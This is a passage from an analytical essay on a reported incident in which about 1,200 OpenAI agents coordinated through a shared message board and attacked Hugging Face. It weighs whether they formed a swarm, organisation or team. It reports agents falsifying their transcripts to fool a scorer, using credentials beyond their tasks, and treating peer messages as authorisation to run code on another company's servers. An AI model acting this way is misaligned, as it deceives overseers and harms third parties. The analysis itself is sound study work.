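But Seth also says that agents do not assume things, think things or figure things out. This is harder to accept, because the agents spent most of their effort on getting around a check that did not exist. To explain why, one has to say that they had read about the check and took it to be in use. A commenter on Newport's post argued that talk of what the agents "believed" yields a testable prediction, namely that without this belief they would not have done much of what they did. A stricter writer could avoid the word "believed" by saying that the agents' histories contained text describing the check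 and that their later output depended on it, but this longer description makes the same prediction.

Several of Seth's opponents rely on this practical advantage. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with the essay, told Axios that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without such language. Goedecke argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that treating agents as human-like is a better way to predict what they will do. Patel replied that the behaviour makes no sense without ideas such as intention and collaboration, according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. None of these arguments requires agents to be conscious, so they do not really contradict Seth on the point he cares about most.

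The comparison with water has a different problem. The code around the model contained no instruction to leave notes for other agents. That behaviour came from the model, whose numbers no programmer chose by hand, and from the text in its history, some of which other agents had written. Each step was as mechanical as Seth says, but in July the agents' messages kept changing the conditions for the next step. Knowing that water runs downhill isn't enough to predict where it will go when the slope keeps changing.

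### The missing orchestrator

Newport's version of the argument originally relied on the idea that a main loop hands out parts of its own job. If the Hugging Face attack had worked this way, the main loop would have imposed the order among the agents, and that order would have needed no further explanation. An investigator could have found the plan by reading the main loop's prompt.

Newport's correction of 1 September accepted that the loops were independent, which removed that explanation. The correction doesn't affect most of the post, since each agent was still a simple loop. Nor does it affect Newport's broader warning that if a company links thousands of such steps together and executes whatever the model suggests, it is playing "an extended game of actuated telephone" and should expect a garbled version of its original goal.

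Another reader objected that the agents' conduct was not garbled at all, since they chose a few technical goals and pursued them intelligently and persistently. The record partly supports both views. Much of the agents' work was skilled, but it served a goal that had drifted far from the task OpenAI had set. The correction does leave Newport's explanation incomplete, because the work was divided without an orchestrator and something else must explain how.

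### A protocol that no engineer wrote

In most distributed systems, engineers decide what a message must contain, who may change a file and what happens when two workers claim the same job. In Linda, for example, a worker that takes a task removes it from the shared space, and the software guarantees that no other worker gets it. On OpenAI's server, a claim was only a folder name, which other agents could respect, overlook or ignore.

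The agents made up their rules as they went along, and some of the rules seem to have begun by accident. Wijk and colleagues suspect that PHASEONE10841 put "zz" at the start of its messages partly because it had seen an entry called "zzhacked" when it first looked at the store. Other rules began as bargains. One agent offered to watch over a file for another if the other would do the same, so that the files would survive if either agent crashed. Engineers regularly keep copies of data on several machines for the same reason, but they usually arrange this themselves rather than having the machines negotiate it.

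Because nobody had written the rules down, outsiders had to work them out from the messages. Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of some large project until their third visit, when they learned it was part of an agent's name. They were also unsure for some time whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent. In an ordinary distributed system, they could have looked up both points in the documentation.

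The Thoughtworks case lies between a designed protocol and an improvised one. Engineers there supplied a specification with numbered sections, told the agents to write plans linked to those sections and made the rule about saving changes, while the agents discovered on their own that they could use these to coordinate. Edwards-Alexander later identified the single prompt that had set off the behaviour, but doubts that it would reliably work again and has started to build a proper blackboard for coordination. This is a practical reason not to treat improvised and designed protocols as equal, since engineers know that a designed protocol exists and can test it before they depend on it.

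Someone who holds the ordinary-software view can accept all of this. Mailboxes, heartbeats, owners and signatures appear throughout the technical writing that language models learn from. It is impressive that a model produces them when several programs share a crowded folder, but programming models are meant to do this kind of thing.

### How much the training explains

A stronger reply is that OpenAI had trained the agents to work together. The economist Christian Catalini, who also criticized Patel's essay, attributed the behavior to training: "They're solving the problem we repeatedly benchmaxxed them on!" Benchmaxxing means training a model hard to get high test scores. Salvaggio likewise finds the note-passing "not unexpected" in a model trained to coordinate, and Newport's correction mentions the same possibility.

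OpenAI's technical report gives this view considerable support. A model can use the official collaboration tool from its training to start a small number of subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange information with them. In rare cases, agents without the tool also collaborated, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. It is therefore misleading to describe the first notes as the spontaneous start of cooperation among programs that had only worked alone. One OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that such training could also explain why agents followed requests on the board as if they were instructions.

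It may also explain the agents' generosity. The investigators noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. With the official tool, all the agents work on the same task, so a model that helps its peers also advances its own work. In ExploitGym, each agent had its own task, and helping another agent could leave it less time for that task. If the habit of helping carried over from the official tool to ExploitGym, there is no need to suppose that the agents had developed loyalty to a group.

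The official tool, however, gives a model a few subagents and a clear line of command. OpenAI acknowledges that the message board put its models in a situation outside their usual training, with agents on independent tasks collaborating through a channel nobody had provided. In the debate under Newport's post, one reader argued that collaboration could not be "emergent" in a model built to collaborate. Another replied that handing work to subagents is different, and that it was far from obvious that hundreds of agents with separate goals and no manager could organise themselves. Training accounts well for the agents' willingness to cooperate, but less well for how they organised themselves, such as which agents became coordinators and which rules the others followed.

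A direct test would be to give the same tasks and the same shared server to two versions of the model, one with the collaboration training and one without. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test because they had no access to the internal model, and OpenAI stopped running it on 25 July. Even a clear result would show only where the behaviour came from. Having been trained to collaborate would not rule out the agents being a swarm, just as training together does not stop rowers from being a crew.

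### When data works as an instruction

The comparison with blackboards is weakest on whether a message can change its recipient's purpose, a difference that the phrase "exchanging data" hides. In Hearsay-II, an entry on the blackboard could change what the syllable module worked on, but not the module's purpose, which the developers had fixed in code. For a language-model agent, the original task and a note from a stranger are both text in the same history, so the note can change what the agent is trying to do.

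OpenAI describes a case of this during the attack. An agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's system, recognised that it had no authority to do so, and paused. Another agent then wrote GO on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the message came from a program with no more authority than it had and nothing else had changed. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident, and it is now building training tasks to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. But it also says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and that this "swarm" was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

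This, too, has precedents in ordinary computing. Security engineers have dealt for decades with data that a machine treats as instructions. In 1988 a worm, or self-copying program, spread to thousands of computers on the early internet, and nobody needed a theory of collective minds to explain it. However, a person had written the worm's instructions, and they were the same on every computer. OpenAI's agents wrote new messages in response to what they read, so no one could have predicted what the group would do next by studying a single program.

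Unlike "programs sharing a drive", the word "swarm" conveys that one agent's post could redirect hundreds of others. Someone who knew only about the shared drive would have had little reason to expect so many agents to join the same attack within hours. But "swarm" also suggests a group without leaders, which fits poorly with coordinators who sent out hundreds of assignments.

The claim that sharing data creates no new actor is harder to judge. Hearsay-II and SETI@home show that programs can share data without forming a new actor, but these examples don't prove that programs never form one. A company's employees also do little more than exchange speech and documents, yet people readily say that the company decided something or broke the law. Seth's objection to talk of "sacrifice" suggests testing whether a thing is conscious or alive, but companies would fail that test too.

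## The view that the agents acted as a group

People talk about what a company did because the company often explains more than any one employee does. If a bad policy stays in force as staff come and go, the policy explains why customers keep losing money. The best argument for treating OpenAI's agents as a group is similar, and it works even if they had no shared mind. It requires only that some of what happened between 8 and 13 July depended on things that no single agent supplied or kept going, such as a project that changed hands several times or a rule that agents followed long after another agent had introduced it.

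### Projects that changed hands

The attempt to understand the machine resets is a good example, because the transcript of any one agent would contain only part of it. Early on 9 July, an agent called 10147 reported that its machine had crashed and restarted, and asked whether agents could cause this deliberately. As more resets occurred, MIFF46393 coined the name RESETWATCH for reports about them. PHASEONE[big] put US58 in charge of the subject, but US58 made little progress. C99AD tried to build an automatic monitor, set it off by accident and apologised to the board. NEWSIG finally built one that worked, and posted its signals under the name RESETWATCH. According to Wijk and colleagues, the monitor appears to have caught a reset early on 12 July.

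A project could continue even after the agent that proposed it had dropped it. Agent 49903 proposed the experiments on the scorer but removed its own shortly before submitting its work. Other agents returned to the idea. On 11 July, URI23816B sent back part of the scorer's command, and later agents used that part to design more precise experiments.

Sharing a method also seems to have mattered more than discovering one. At least three agents had separately found ways to falsify parts of their own transcripts, but their methods did not spread. On the afternoon of 9 July, GSTX[big] announced its own method and posted ready-made code. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had falsified something. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the earlier methods failed to spread, and some of their reconstructed times may be wrong. But one of the three earlier agents stopped running about 22 seconds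 after it succeeded, and neither of the others seems to have posted anything as easy to use.

New agents also took over old roles. The attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early 12 July, but by the next day an agent called CDA23 was coordinating work on OpenAI's package server and probably what remained of the attack. The investigators believe CDA23 developed the signature scheme largely so that agents could prove who had sent a HOLD or a go-ahead.

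In these cases, the outcome depended little on which agent did the work. C99AD failed to build a monitor and NEWSIG succeeded, but without the board NEWSIG would not have known about the reports that made a monitor worth building. An explanation that describes 1,200 agents one by one includes many details that did not affect the outcome and can easily miss the board's role.

OpenAI's repair of the server limits this argument. The company erased the first board on 6 July, and within two days agents had started another with no old messages to copy. The tendency to start a board therefore came from the model and its training. The group is still needed to explain details that training could not have settled. For example, two agents separately invented mailboxes and labelled them "MAILBOX" and "INBOX", and an agent that later looked into a mailbox labelled "INBOX" copied that label for its own.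 Another run of the same model might well produce mailboxes again, but agents could copy a different label.

The evidence also comes from selected cases. The investigators had their AI analysts search every transcript for large joint projects and for team structures, but had no time to use much of the results. The best-documented projects may therefore be better organised than the typical one.

### Risks taken for other agents

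The second part of the argument concerns agents that put their own scores at risk. KAM1196A had promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task. It reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Later it tried to postpone the experiment by two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its word. KAM1196A's "gut" was not to throw away its remaining budget, but after weighing this against "continuity and fairness", it decided to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it took part.

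KAM1196A's task alone can't explain that decision, because the task gave it only reasons to refuse. The explanation also has to include the promise, the coordinator's plan and the value of the result to other agents.

KAM1196A may not have thought it was giving up much, because it believed it was "poisoned" and expected a low score whatever it did. The same was true of the agent that accepted "permadeath". Agents that still had something to lose were more careful, as 49903 was when it removed its own experiment. But at least one agent accepted some risk while it still hoped to pass. It set up the experiment after noting that the information would help others "but we don't need" it. The records therefore show agents making sacrifices for one another, but the largest mostly came from agents that thought they had already failed.

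### Patel's three civilisations

Writers who think the agents acted as a group differ in how much they claim. Patel (2026) makes the boldest claims in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, which gives the agents a political history. In this account, the first civilisation lasted from May until the server outage on 4 July, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's own systems. Patel likens PHASEONE10841 to Philip of Macedon and PHASEONE[big] to Alexander the Great, who inherited Philip's kingdom and expanded it. Patel also suggests that a few hours of failure probably felt to the agents like a "human-subjective-week" of frustrated effort.

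Patel's essay, a plain-English guide to two long technical reports, gets most of the events right. Its comparison with kings, which casts PHASEONE10841 as Philip, is less reliable. Patel writes that PHASEONE10841 was delighted by the "underground brotherhood it had created", and cites a line from the agent's reasoning as support. But in that line, the agent describes many agents discovering messaging at the same time. Wijk and colleagues conclude that PHASEONE10841 did not fully understand its own part in starting the board.

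The comparison to Philip and Alexander also fits poorly because PHASEONE10841 remained active after PHASEONE[big] arrived. PHASEONE[big] asked for PHASEONE10841's notes and called it a predecessor, so there was a real handover of research. But PHASEONE10841 still had some budget left and was testing another agent's methods hours later. PHASEONE[big] also had no formal position to inherit. It gained influence by sending assignments that other agents chose to accept.

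The succession of civilisations is also only partly real. In a popular summary posted the next day, the historian Bregman (2026) wrote that each new generation of agents "carried on where the last group stopped". This fairly describes the agents that found keys, code and signed messages on the server after 13 July. It is wrong about the agents that started the July board, which had no old messages to build on and were linked to the earlier agents only by the model.

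Small changes in retelling made the agents seem more human. The investigators marked their paraphrases of the agents' reasoning with curly brackets, and the word "[Excitement]" in the line about PHASEONE10841's discovery is part of one such paraphrase. Bregman quotes an agent as calling its experiment "altruistic", but that sentence is also the investigators' paraphrase. Bregman adds that such agents knew they would lose their score by running the experiments, whereas the investigators describe a risk of failing.

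### A society with a dialect

Leech and Fraser (2026) make a more moderate claim in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*. They describe "a complex society of AIs" with a group identity, its own dialect, a merit-based hierarchy and much spontaneous cooperation. Most of these claims about how the agents behaved can be checked against the records.

The dialect is the easiest to confirm. Agents wrote tens of thousands of messages in a compressed style that outsiders found hard to read, and they shared a vocabulary. It included "poisoned" and "laneDead", which one agent used to report that its line of attack had stopped working. The length limit on folder names partly explains the style, but it cannot explain the choice of words.

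Group identity is harder to establish. Agents wrote about "peers" and "the collective", and some acted accordingly. But their use of "we" is weak evidence, because the model also uses "we" when an agent reasons about itself. One agent that had seen its own flag wrote, "We just poisoned ourselves", meaning only itself. Counting every "we" as a reference to the group would greatly overstate the group feeling in the transcripts.

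The agents did form a hierarchy, but merit explains only part of it. JAN183411's rise is consistent with merit, since it became a coordinator soon after it was the first to run code on Hugging Face's servers. PHASEONE[big] owed much of its rise to its large budget and the research it received. *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026) discusses how a hierarchy could arise in a world that began without one, and calls the result a "Big Man polity". Anthropologists use "big man" for a leader without formal office who gains followers through persuasion and generosity. That term describes PHASEONE[big] better than a comparison with Alexander does, because PHASEONE[big] could not force any agent to obey. It is also more accurate than Axios's summary, "They built an organization", which could suggest fixed offices.

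Leech and Fraser also argue that agents treated the board as an authority, apparently giving it the same weight as instructions from OpenAI. One agent found login details for a cloud service, noted that nothing on the board prohibited using them, and concluded that it was free to explore what they gave access to. Another saw a private key in some logs and appealed to the board for urgent containment, although it could have looked for a way to tell a human. But the board's authority was inconsistent, since agents also broke HOLDs and overwrote one another's work.

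Leech and Fraser give some figures that go beyond the investigators' findings. They write that 533 agents joined the attack, but that is the number of early board users among whom Wijk and colleagues measured participation. They also infer that around 50 agents declined. Fewer than 10% of the 533 stayed out, but an agent could stay out without refusing, and the investigators describe only one that refused outright.

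Their statement that two-thirds of new attackers were "apparently motivated by power-seeking" is based on one of the AI analyst's overlapping labels, "broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials", which it gave to 66 of 100 agents. For about nine agents in ten, the analyst listed the scorer, solutions or transcripts as the main motive. An agent that wants a login to read about a test is seeking access, but "power-seeking" suggests it wants power for more general use.

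### Safety and the shared environment

The most modest version of this view does not require the agents to have formed a society. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, which Bariach (2026) wrote with Harry Law, begins with a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back and catch nothing, while the ten that carry on come home with full holds, so fewer captains may heed the next warning. Making each captain kinder won't solve the problem if the harbour keeps rewarding those who ignore warnings.

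Bariach and Law define unruly swarms as populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict from the alignment of the individual agents, that is, from whether each one acts on human values. They expect this because a collection of well-behaved agents may still behave badly as a whole, and because in practice some agents in any shared environment will have different values or none. Among people, law and reputation restrain those who would gain by breaking the rules. Bariach and Law compare agents without such restraints to people in the "state of nature", the condition of constant distrust that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described in 1651. They want developers to work as seriously on the conditions in which agents interact as on the agents themselves.

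OpenAI's records support the general point that agents' behavior depends on their environment. Agents with impossible tasks, a writable shared server and large budgets behaved very differently from agents working alone on tasks they could solve. The fishing story fits less well because its captains compete for fish and the selfish ones win. OpenAI's agents mostly helped one another, shared discoveries freely and invented rules to avoid getting in each other's way. This cooperation helped them attack another company. An environment can be dangerous because its agents cooperate too well, and giving them better ways to cooperate might increase that danger.

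### Goals, plans and organisation

An AI-assisted section of Venkatesh Rao's newsletter Contraptions takes a position between Patel and the sceptics by distinguishing three kinds of autonomy. Goal autonomy would mean inventing a new final goal, wanted for its own sake, and according to the newsletter nobody has shown that this happened. Planning autonomy means working out how to reach a goal without instructions, which the agents clearly did. Organisational autonomy means that agents arrange roles and rules among themselves, which these agents appear to have done to a real but limited degree.

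The first judgment is sound. The goal of passing the test can explain almost everything the agents did, including the attack. The difficult borderline case is when agents helped others with different tasks, because this did nothing for the helper's own score. One agent noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" from its original challenge. OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, so the helping might equally have been a new goal or an old habit in an unfamiliar setting, and the records are not enough to tell which.

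Separating these meanings shows that both sides conclude more than their evidence supports. People who see a civilisation treat evidence of planning as evidence of ambition and a will to power. Sceptics argue that because the agents had no new goal, their organisation was nothing unusual either. Neither conclusion follows, because a group can organise itself to pursue a goal that somebody else has set, as most companies and armies do.

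### Comparisons that bring in too much

The newsletter mainly warns against what it calls "narrative overcompletion". Its example is James Thurber's 1939 story "The Secret Life of Walter Mitty", in which ordinary events set off heroic daydreams. When Mitty drives past a hospital, he reasonably thinks of surgery, but he then imagines himself as a famous surgeon in the middle of an emergency, which nothing on the street suggested. A good comparison can mislead in the same way. Readers trust it because parts of it are right, and then accept other features that nobody observed.

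The newsletter recommends keeping what an agent did separate from how the agent described it and from what an interpreter makes of it. Applied to the most common words for the incident, this gives:

| Word | What the records show | What the word can add |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | One agent posted its notes and another used them | A bond beyond having the same task |
| Sacrifice | Agents ran experiments that could fail their own tasks | Devotion to the others |
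| Death | A run stopped | A life, and a wish to keep it |
| Excitement | Reasoning contained phrases such as "OH MY GOD!" | A feeling |
| Culture | Agents copied mailboxes and signatures from one another | Shared values and a people who hold them |

The middle column is enough to support the argument that the group explains what happened. That argument requires only that NEWSIG took up RESETWATCH, not that it cared about the project. Loyalty would require more, because a loyal member stays even when it would do better by leaving, and no agent on the board is known to have clearly faced that choice. Whether the agents had a culture depends on the definition. Biologists use the word for behaviour that animals learn from one another, such as local dialects of birdsong, and the copied mailboxes would qualify. Patel's "civilization" implies much more, including a way of life that lasts longer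 than a few days.

The newsletter says that Mitty's mistake extends beyond the agents' admirers to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI risk, who saw the agents' mutual help as a sign of functional decision theory. In that theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every copy that reasons as it does. Trained teamwork, imitation of a role or ordinary reciprocity would have produced much the same behaviour. The newsletter also objects that the agents' belief about the scorer was false but still counted in their favour, on the grounds that a well-designed test would have had such a check. If right and wrong guesses both count as support for a theory, the incident cannot test it.

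The newsletter used AI to help write this critical essay about how people misread language models. The use of AI is a reason to check the essay's facts against the original reports, but it doesn't affect whether the reasoning holds.

### Whether ordinary parts make an ordinary whole

Sceptics argue that each agent was just a loop that wrote names into a folder, so 1,200 agents were just 1,200 such loops. In response, the newsletter compares the agents to ants. An ant trail consists only of ants and scent, but a chemist who knew everything about the scent would still not know why the trail leads to food. The chemist would also need to know how ants respond to the scent other ants have left.

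This reply shows only that ordinary parts can form an interesting whole, not that they always do. SETI@home had millions of ordinary parts, but its designers' plan explains nearly everything it did. The case that OpenAI's agents acted as a group depends on finding outcomes that nobody designed and that the parts alone do not explain, such as a method that spread only after one agent had published it well.

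Locking the server would certainly have stopped the messages, but this doesn't show that the incident was only a security failure, as a related argument claims. Washing away the scent would likewise break up an ant trail, even though ants do act as a group. The success of such a remedy would therefore not be evidence against the view that the agents acted as a group.

The newsletter suggests an experiment that could provide such evidence. Researchers would fix OpenAI's security mistakes, then deliberately give many agents a safe shared store and hard, separate tasks. If coordinators and conventions appeared again, bad security would explain the escape but not the organisation. To test what the organisation depends on, researchers could describe the other agents as rivals, strip words such as "peer" from the messages while keeping the facts, or let agents leave notes for later agents but not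 talk to those running at the same time. Anthropic's experiments with forums are similar, but its agents shared a job from the start, which gave them a reason to organise that OpenAI's agents lacked.

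## Whether the agents fit the technical definition of a swarm

The ant trail in the newsletter's argument is also the standard example in the scientific study of swarms. Researchers in that field have defined the word "swarm", so readers can compare OpenAI's agents with the definition and see where they differ.

### How ants settle on the shorter path

An ant that has found food leaves scent on the ground as it walks, and other ants tend to take the path that smells stronger. Suppose 100 ants travel between a nest and some food by two paths, one twice as long as the other. In each round, an ant on the short path has time for two trips and an ant on the long path for one. Every trip adds one unit of scent, and half of the old scent evaporates. If $s$ and $l$ are the amounts on the short and long paths, and the ants divide in proportion to them, the amounts after the round are:

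$$s' = \frac{s}{2} + 200\cdot\frac{s}{s+l}, \qquad l' = \frac{l}{2} + 100\cdot\frac{l}{s+l}$$

If both paths start with 100 units of scent, the ants split evenly. The 50 on the short path add 100 units and the 50 on the long path add 50. Half the old scent evaporates, so the paths hold 150 and 100 units, and in the next round 60% of the ants take the short path. The share rises to 85% after five rounds and 96% after ten, although no ant has compared the two paths. Without evaporation, the share would be 77% after ten rounds, because the old scent on the long path would keep attracting ants.

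Real ants can keep using a longer route when a shorter one is available. In the late 1980s, biologists in Brussels gave colonies two bridges of different lengths, and the ants usually settled on the shorter one. When the biologists added the shorter bridge only after the ants had marked the longer one with scent, most ants stayed on the longer bridge because the scent faded too slowly.

Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. One animal leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace changes what another does later. The folder names on OpenAI's server were such traces, but they did not fade. Less than a day after the main board began, its top-level list was 14 megabytes long, according to Wijk and colleagues. Outdated or mistaken messages stayed in the list unchanged. A reader could discount a message for age only if the writer had included the time, as many seem to have done.

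### From flocks to robots

In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds can flock without a leader or a view of the whole flock if each one follows three rules. Each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches the speed and direction of those nearby, and moves towards their average position.

At about the same time, Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" to describe groups of simple robots. According to Şahin, Girgin and colleagues, Beni first meant it as a "buzz word". The term soon spread to biology and computing, helped by the 1999 book *Swarm Intelligence*, in which Eric Bonabeau, Marco Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz described how insect behaviour can inspire algorithms. One such algorithm, ant colony optimisation, uses artificial scent to look for short routes through a network.

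The roboticist Erol Şahin worried that people would apply the term "swarm robotics" to whatever they were already doing, so he proposed a definition and five criteria in *Swarm Robotics* (2005). In 2024, OpenAI named a framework Swarm, although it ran one agent at a time.

Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) used that framework in *LLM-Powered Swarms* to test whether language models can behave like a swarm. They built a flock and an ant colony, and compared them with versions that followed ordinary programmed rules. The language models could imitate swarm behaviour, but their flock needed roughly 300 times as much computing time as the rule-based one.

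### Şahin's five criteria

By Şahin's definition, swarm robotics studies how to design many fairly simple robots so that the group behaviour a designer wants emerges from local interactions. OpenAI did not want the behaviour it got, but ants have no designer either, so this need not rule its agents out. The criteria are more informative:

| Criterion | What Şahin asks for | OpenAI's agents, 8–13 July | Verdict |
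|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Robots with bodies that act on the world themselves | Acted on files and servers without human direction, but had no bodies | Partial fit |
| Large numbers | Many robots, or methods that would work for many | About 1,200 | Fit |
| Few kinds of member | A few large groups of similar robots | About 95% of those in the attack ran on one model | Fit |
| Members weak on their own | Robots that need a group to do the task, or do it better in one | Highly capable, but needed others to learn about the scorer | Partial fit |
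| Local sensing and communication | Robots that sense and signal only over a limited range | Any agent could read and write to the whole board | No fit |

Şahin's criteria are meant to measure how far the word "swarm" applies, and he warns against using them as a checklist. The word applies to these agents to some extent.

The agents' lack of physical bodies is the least important way they depart from the definition. Şahin requires bodies because the subject is robotics, and excludes sensor networks because they can only observe, whereas OpenAI's agents could act. The artificial ants in ant colony optimisation, a form of swarm intelligence, also have no bodies.

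Şahin notes that most people would accept even 10 to 20 robots as a swarm. The harder requirement is that the method of coordination should keep working as the group grows. The board kept working only because the agents changed it, moving some of their messages into mailboxes and other folders when the main list became unwieldy.

The agents fit the similarity criterion better than their division of labour might suggest. Şahin says that teams of football-playing robots mostly fall outside swarm robotics because somebody gives each robot its role before the match. OpenAI's agents had different tasks and budgets, but they took on roles such as recruiter or coordinator while they were running, so the assignments that PHASEONE[big] sent don't count against them under this criterion.

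### Members that are clever but still need help

Many definitions of a swarm require simple members. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, contrasts systems of a few complex agents with swarms of many simple ones, whose group behaviour emerges "at a scale beyond the reasoning of the agents themselves". OpenAI's agents were both numerous and complex, so they fit neither category fully. PHASEONE[big], for example, reasoned about how to coordinate a "broad coalition".

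Şahin's own criterion is less strict. A robot must be weak relative to its task, but its hardware and software can be of any complexity. A single ant, for example, may be competent but unable to drag a large insect home.

Whether OpenAI's agents were weak therefore depends on the task. A single agent could have passed with a calculated flag, but studying the scorer took several agents, who needed one another for that job as much as the ants do. No number of agents could break an impossible target in the intended way.

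### A board that everyone could read

The clearest mismatch is the message board. Şahin allows a channel that reaches every robot if its only use is to load the same program onto all of them. Using such a channel to coordinate breaks the criterion, because the robots would no longer depend on local contact and the method might fail in a larger group. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) describes tests that apply the same restriction to language models, strictly limiting what each agent can perceive and communicate to see whether they still coordinate.

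OpenAI's agents had no such limits. Wijk and colleagues counted 24,778 messages aimed at particular agents, out of about 63,000 text messages, whereas an ant cannot leave scent for one particular ant on the other side of the colony. But the board was so crowded that an agent could not pay attention to everything on it. Their count includes 19,504 messages that used mailboxes, so by the end much of the traffic had moved into smaller spaces. These spaces were loosely local, although any agent could still open them.

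The agents' use of language does not settle whether they are a swarm. Şahin writes that some bacterial signals simply trigger an action, while a cell's response to others also depends on its current state and history. An agent's response to a message on the board likewise depended on its history, although the messages were much richer than any chemical signal and could contain questions, deadlines and reasons. Şahin also suggests, borrowing an idea from bacteria, that a robot about to be destroyed by a hazard could send the others a last signal. Some agents did something similar when they arranged for a message to go out after they had stopped.

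Leadership is a bigger obstacle than language to classing the agents as a swarm. Social insects have no central control, which Şahin counts as one reason they are so hard to get rid of. OpenAI's agents had no central control either, but they had coordinators, which a flock does not have.

### When the agents looked most like a swarm

The episodes of the incident differed widely in how much they resembled a swarm, so a single verdict on the whole incident would be misleading. The experiments on the scorer were the least swarm-like because they relied on recruiters and volunteers, and a research department that worked this way would not usually be called a swarm.

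The rush to attack Hugging Face on 11 July looks much more like a swarm. Posts about one agent's discovery drew in the others, most of which seem to have joined without an assignment.

Şahin describes a similar process in a kind of amoeba. The cells feed separately while food is plentiful. When it runs out, they release pulses of a chemical, and a cell that a pulse reaches releases a larger one. Between 10,000 and 100,000 cells gather this way and form a slug that can crawl. OpenAI's agents also tended to seek one another out when they were not making progress on their own tasks, and their posts reinforced one another much as the pulses do. Unlike the amoebas, the agents could read why others were gathering, and at least one decided to stay away after reading the posts.

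Better evidence about how agents chose their work could change this conclusion. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the members of a swarm can be intelligent as long as the behaviour that produces the swarm is simple, as when people in a crowd follow those in front. The July attack would fit the definition well if the transcripts showed that most agents read only a few entries and joined whichever project seemed busiest, but badly if they showed that most agents weighed several projects and chose one for its likely results.

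Losing a few members should make little difference to a swarm. Researchers could also test whether the group depended on its coordinators by stopping only them and seeing whether the other agents carried on, and how soon new coordinators replaced them. The sharp fall in activity on 12 July does not settle this, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time as the coordinators.

### Tribe, organisation or team

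Morris, who studies how groups form norms and trust, thinks "swarm" is the wrong word. In Morris's account, a swarm forms when each member reacts to its neighbours, whereas the members of a tribe all share a pool of knowledge. Human tribes built this knowledge in three stages. People first imitated their peers, which created norms. They then copied prestigious members, which created ideals that some would make sacrifices for. Finally, they preserved the ways of the past, which gave the community lasting institutions. Morris believes OpenAI's agents went through the same stages in a few days.

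Morris has identified the right weakness in "swarm", since Şahin's last criterion excludes a board that everyone can read. The evidence for the three stages is uneven. The spread of mailboxes is good evidence of imitation. Prestige is harder to establish, because agents may have followed a coordinator for its useful information rather than its standing. One agent followed a teammate's precedent before restoring a missing file, which hints at tradition, but the evidence is weak because the precedent dated only from earlier that week.

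Morris also describes some events in more human terms than the records support. Morris writes that the agents rewrote the record to give a favourable account of their past, much as people manage their reputations. Wijk and colleagues found that, in every case they saw, the agents' stated aim in altering transcripts was to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader. Morris writes that agents created "identity badges" after impersonators appeared, but the only impersonation the investigators describe was accidental, and the agent responsible reported it.

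The examples also blur Morris's contrast. Morris counts the subagents in Anthropic's research tool as a swarm, although a lead agent assigns their work. The subagents do not react to neighbours as birds do, so they fit neither Morris's own description of a swarm nor Şahin's.

The term "organisation" has the advantage of covering assignments and specialised roles. Axios uses it alongside "swarm" and calls PHASEONE[big] "the new boss". A boss normally has authority over a known staff, but PHASEONE[big] had neither authority nor a list of members, and other agents made most of the assignments. "Organisation" fits some of the projects on the board better than the board as a whole.

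The word "team" fits smaller groups of the agents well. Agents with identical tasks formed what they called "exact task" teams, and the agents that guarded a shared file knew one another's roles and had rules about who could change it. The word fits all 1,200 agents less well, because most had different tasks and many never dealt with one another.

"Team" can also suggest that somebody assembled the members. Fortune's (2026) report on OpenAI's Black Hat talk describes the model as having "spun out multiple iterations of itself", which sounds as if a lead agent started its own helpers. OpenAI's technical report instead describes agents in separate runs that discovered one another through the server.

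When OpenAI discusses the security lessons, it mostly uses the term "agent collective", which is harder to misapply because it means only that the agents acted together. No single one of the more colourful words fits every case, so "agent collective" is a reasonable name for the whole group, with "team" for the smaller groups inside it and "swarm" for the rush of 11 July.

### The agents' own use of "swarm"

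OpenAI's agents also called what they had found a swarm. One that had just found the board reasoned, "Wow huge distributed agent swarm", and considered joining one of its projects. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* gives more examples from the Black Hat talk, including an agent that planned to share stolen logins and wrote "Exposing creds to swarm". Other agents used "collective", "peers" or "other agents".

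According to the post, the word "swarm" may have affected what the agents did. This idea draws on *The Artificial Self*, a paper by Douglas and colleagues, which argues that how an AI system sees itself influences its behaviour. A language model might see itself as one running instance, as the underlying model or as a character it is playing, and a conversation can easily change which view it takes.

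According to the post, this could have created a feedback loop on the board, in which agents read messages that treated them as members of a swarm, began to describe themselves that way, and wrote similar messages that had the same effect on others. An agent that sees itself as part of a swarm may also be more willing to take on work from strangers, copy what they do and put the group's interests first. The word's everyday associations with locusts and invasion might even have made the attack more destructive.

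There is little evidence for the last suggestion, that the agents behaved like locusts. One agent found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, and decided not to do either because of the ethical risk, though it carried on with the attack.

The rest of the hypothesis is more plausible, though the quotations cannot establish it. The agent that wrote "Wow huge distributed agent swarm" had just encountered the board for the first time, so it probably did not learn the word through long contact with other agents. It may have used a common product term for what it saw. Newport also cites research which found that models sometimes produce plausible reasoning unrelated to how they reached an answer. An agent could therefore write "swarm" in its reasoning without the idea influencing its next action.

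### Identity or an exchange of favours

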